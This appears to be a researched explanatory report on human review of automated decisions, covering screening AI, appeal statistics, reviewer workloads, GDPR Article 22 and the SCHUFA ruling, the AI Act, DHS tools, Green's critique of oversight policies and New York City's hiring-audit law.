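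*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested an AI system on old scans. The system gave scores below 10 to 60% of interval cancers and to 7.3% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read those scans. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at the time, so a low score was not necessarily a mistake.

Results from other countries are similar, though they don't come from randomised trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while the recall rate hardly changed. In Denmark, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, and the amount of reading fell by a third.

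ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used AI as an extra reader whose results the radiologists did not see. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a high AI score sent a scan to a joint meeting even if the radiologists had found nothing. This can catch cancers that they miss, but it does not reduce their reading workload if two radiologists still read every scan.

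### Why appeals give a poor estimate of the error rate

In the benefits example, 12% of refusals are wrong, but reviewers reverse about 37% of appeals, because wrongly refused people are four times as likely to appeal as rightly refused people. If only wrongly refused people appealed, the reversal rate would rise to 94% without any change in the algorithm.

American health insurance shows a similar gap. Most people covered by Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65, have a private Medicare Advantage plan that requires advance approval for some treatments. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined a random sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13% of denied requests had met Medicare's rules.

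Patients and their doctors appealed 7.5% of denials that year, and insurers at least partly reversed more than 80% of the denials appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Appeals therefore reversed about six in every 100 denials. If the 13% is right for the whole year, roughly half or more of the wrongful denials stood. The comparison is rough because the sample covered one week and 15 large insurers. An appeal may also succeed because it supplies a missing document, not because the insurer made a mistake. The figures do not separate decisions made by software from those made by staff.

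In 2024 insurers denied 4.1 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the ones appealed. This is another case of the selective labels problem, because we see appeal results only for the denials that people appealed. If they had appealed every denial, insurers could have reversed anywhere from 9% to 98% of them.

The reversal rate also varies with the type of care. Insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for stays in skilled nursing facilities, compared with 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may sometimes reverse a denial to keep the case from reaching an independent reviewer, whose disagreement would hurt the plan's quality rating. Even so, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations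 Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) concludes that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care. It also raises concern about the 82% of skilled nursing denials that nobody appealed.

Few appeals may mean that most people accept the decision, or that people don't know they can appeal. Michigan reversed about 70% of the fraud findings it reviewed, even though nobody had appealed them, often because people had not seen the notices in time.

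KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that Americans buy for themselves on a federal website. Customers appealed fewer than 1% of about 85 million denied claims. In a 2023 survey, only 34% of people with such plans knew they had a right to an outside review. Some customers may also have thought the sum too small to be worth appealing.

In content moderation, the reversal rate depends heavily on who hears the appeal and which cases they count. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from an independent body that hears disputes about social media, gives a reversal rate of 59% for cases in which the centre saw the content.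 In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content and the centre found for the user by default. Including those cases raises the rate to 88%.

An agency can get a better estimate by also reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. In the benefits example, about 10% of these would be wrong. Combining this result with the results of the appeals would give the true figure of 12%.

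### Reviewers' time, targets and authority

A reviewer's error rate depends partly on how long they have for each case. Suppose managers halve that time. Each review now costs $15, but reviewers are wrong 12% of the time, so the threshold rises from 9% to 13.5%. If the agency keeps sending them the 1,500 cases in which the algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, it will spend $22,500 and make 30 more errors than if it had let the algorithm decide.

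If officers are given only the difficult cases, their old quota can become unworkable. If easy cases take five minutes and hard ones take 30, an officer whose cases are 80% easy can decide 48 in an eight-hour day. Once the algorithm takes the easy cases, the officer can decide only 16. Keeping the quota at 48 would leave ten minutes for each case that needs 30.

EDPS reports that content moderators often have seconds to judge what an automated system has flagged, and that many see violent material without psychological support. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, employees were formally responsible for checking debt notices but issued many without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, describes relying too heavily on a risk score as a predictable result of making fraud decisions under pressure.

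Reviewers also need the power to change the result. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could officially override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

If only a share k of a reviewer's corrections take effect, the rule becomes:

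p > r + C / (k × L)

If managers block half of all overrides, k is 0.5 and the threshold in the original example rises from 9% to 12%. If they block every override, review is never worth paying for.

Reviewers may also put their employer's interests first without being told to. EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals saw recommendations either from an AI designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

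## What does the law require of human review and monitoring, and does it work?

Many rules on automated decisions apply only if no person takes part, so an organisation can sometimes avoid them by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends, even if that employee has no time to read the file or no power to change the result. Some legislators, regulators and courts therefore ask whether the person's involvement is "meaningful", which is harder to establish than whether someone took part.

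### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The most influential rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

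Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains that the EU's Court of Justice had its first chance to interpret Article 22 in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting whether a person will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

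In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not because it lacked the information. The CJEU also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so this kind of scoring is unlawful unless an exception covers it.

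After this ruling, a credit agency is not exempt from Article 22 just because a loan officer at the bank approves each refusal. But the judges gave no figure for how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the article to apply. A bank that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores clearly relies strongly on the score. If its officers approved a fifth of those applicants, it would be less clear whether the bank's reliance was strong enough.

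A second ruling, in 2025, dealt with what people can learn about such a score. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the states' negotiating position in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize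 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament had yet to agree on its own. The GDPR changes were still only a proposal in mid-November, according to Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026), so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

### When is human involvement meaningful?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but they similarly suggested that the reviewer should have the competence and authority to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

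In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's reviewers met this kind of standard. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers brought the case under their right to see the data a company holds on them, a right that Turki notes Uber drivers have used to defend their rights at work.

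California's privacy regulator adopted a more exact test in 2025. A business falls outside the state's rules on automated decisions if a reviewer knows how to interpret the tool's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also allows many automated decisions that the old rule prohibited. Organisations can now generally automate significant decisions if they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention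 and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The British approach relies heavily on people asking for a review. In the benefits example in the previous section, 192 of the 240 wrongly refused applicants never appealed, so a right to human review on request would not have helped them. Green makes the same objection to the European right to human intervention, arguing that many people lack the knowledge or means to use it.

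European and British regulators also warn in their guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. An external audit of VioGén, a tool Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor. That figure alone does not show whether the officers checked each case.

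If managers respond by expecting more overrides, they can make decisions worse. Let e be the algorithm's error rate and o the override rate, with o at least as high as e. Even if the reviewers catch every mistake, the rest of their overrides spoil right answers, so:

best possible change in accuracy = 2e − o

If the algorithm is wrong in 5% of cases, staff who override 10% of its decisions to prove their independence cannot improve its accuracy. At best, they correct five mistakes in every 100 cases and introduce five new ones. If they override 15%, accuracy falls by at least five percentage points.

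### The AI Act's duties and their start dates

The EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems also cover tools that only advise people, so an organisation cannot avoid those duties simply by adding a human reviewer. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A developer can argue that a system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people.

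Developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. After sale, developers must keep collecting data on how the systems perform and report serious incidents to regulators. Organisations using the systems must also monitor them and tell the developer about any risks they find. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers should catch.

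These duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit tools, from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review, and to high-risk AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. Until then, Europeans who want to challenge an automated decision will have to rely mainly on other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

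### The dispute over Homeland Security's tools

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, though some states require human review for particular uses. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that involve facial recognition. In California, a health insurer cannot let software alone decide that a treatment is medically unnecessary.

A memo issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 requires federal agencies to adopt safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including assessing the system's effects, training staff and giving people a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these safeguards. A system is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency can therefore avoid the safeguards by arguing that its staff base their decisions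 mainly on something else.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has made this argument for several tools that the memo presumes to be high-impact. According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), DHS maintains that it does not fully rely on the tools' outputs, because a person reviews them before acting. One example is a surveillance tower that scans the border for people, vehicles and animals and alerts agents when it detects what is likely to be a person. DHS describes the AI as "merely" alerting agents to something it was trained to detect.

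Froude, of the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves and so depend on the alerts to know where to go. An encounter with armed agents can have serious consequences for a migrant even if no arrest follows. Froude raises a similar objection about ELITE, an app that immigration officers use to map possible deportation targets.

DHS is right that an alert is not a decision to arrest anyone. An agent who checks the image and sees a cow can ignore the alert. But the agent never reviews places that produced no alert. The memo's wording also supports Froude, since an output can be "a principal basis" for a decision without being the only one.

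Froude argues more generally that nobody can review an AI's output without being influenced by it. That may be true, but an output can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. In the experiments and field studies described earlier, the influence ranged from barely detectable among college admissions officers to substantial among Kentucky's judges. DHS could provide better evidence by publishing how often agents go out without an alert and how often they disregard one.

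### Green's case against oversight policies

Green argues that most oversight policies rest on the false assumption that people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. Agencies adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one. Green cites evidence that people often override algorithms in the wrong cases, that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong answers, and that automation bias persists after training.

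A second objection is that the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the reoffending tool described earlier, at sentencing. The court required warnings about the tool's weaknesses and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the tool is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is the influence that worried the court.

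Oversight can also shift blame to the people with the least control over the system. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to buy, sell and use such a system bear more responsibility than the officers who trusted it.

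Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool before using it. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by rigorous tests and by whether outsiders can inspect it:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only as far as research shows a benefit | Only people |
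| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only as far as research shows a benefit |

If people were to work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that the combination improves decisions. It would start with quick experiments on laypeople, then test the staff who would use the tool, and keep monitoring them after launch. It would publish its case and could use the tool only after the public or an elected body approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, in which city departments need the council's approval after a public discussion.

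This kind of scrutiny might have helped in Michigan, because the agency would have had to explain publicly why it treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud.

### Replies to Green

Human review can be worth having even if it does not reduce errors. A refused applicant may want somebody to hear their side, explain the refusal and take responsibility for it. Green accepts part of this argument, agreeing that decisions need human judgement when they require ethical reasoning or attention to a person's circumstances. But the argument does not support nominal review, because an officer who hears a claimant's story but has no power to act on it offers little dignity or accountability.

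Another reply is that some reviewers improve accuracy. Green mentions the Allegheny County workers who resisted many wrong scores, and the trials in Dane County and Colorado have since provided stronger evidence. It is therefore unreasonable to assume that no reviewer will help, though these results don't justify assuming that any given reviewer will. They also support Green's demand for testing, since the only way to know whether a particular arrangement works is to measure its results.

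The strict requirements in Green's proposal could keep out a tool that is imperfect but better than current practice. Where the evidence is uncertain, the default is to leave the decision to people, who do not have to pass a similar test. When Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model, it went back to caseworkers who also had biases. Green rightly answers that an agency can reject an algorithm and still pursue other reforms, but it may also change nothing.

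Green also argues that some tools would be unacceptable even with perfect reviewers. If a facial recognition system is unjust because it extends police surveillance, catching all its false matches would not make it just, and might make it harder to oppose.

### What effective oversight needs

The EDPS agrees that human review cannot fix a fundamentally flawed system. Its 2025 guidance, which it says is not a legal interpretation, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need a practical means of intervening, enough information to evaluate a decision, the authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as a commitment to treating people fairly.

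When British school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but this oversight failed because the group had no power to change the algorithm.

The EDPS recommends training reviewers on examples of the system's failures, because research suggests that seeing failures reduces automation bias. For important decisions, two people can review the same case. If the second does not know what the first decided, they cannot simply agree. Where staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the EDPS says organisations should presume the process is automated and apply effective oversight, even if a person formally makes the decision.

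Airport security has a method for measuring whether reviewers are paying attention. Software inserts images of fictional threats into the X-rays of real bags at unpredictable times, then tells screeners whether they caught each one. A benefits agency could similarly plant files with known mistakes among its reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted mistakes, the agency could estimate that they catch about 60% of such errors, give or take ten percentage points.

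The agency would also need to include files it knew the algorithm had decided correctly, since a reviewer who overrode everything would catch every planted mistake. Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the test could make reviewers look better than they are. The test would still be much stronger evidence of meaningful review than an override rate. The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well oversight works, so that regulators and organisations can assess it systematically.

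### Do organisations comply with audit laws?

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, gives an early indication of how audit duties work in practice. Since July 2023, an employer that uses a covered tool has had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, women have an impact ratio of 40 / 50, or 0.8. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

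The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore decide that the law does not apply because a recruiter gives something else at least as much weight as the score, and outsiders can rarely check whether that is true.

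In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and some may have decided that theirs were not covered. The researchers concluded that the law gives employers so much discretion that a missing report does not show whether an employer is complying.

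The city has done little to find out whether employers comply with the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, staff failed to direct 75% of the calls about hiring tools to the right place. Many job applicants would not have known to call, because an employer that ignores the law may never tell them that software screened their application.
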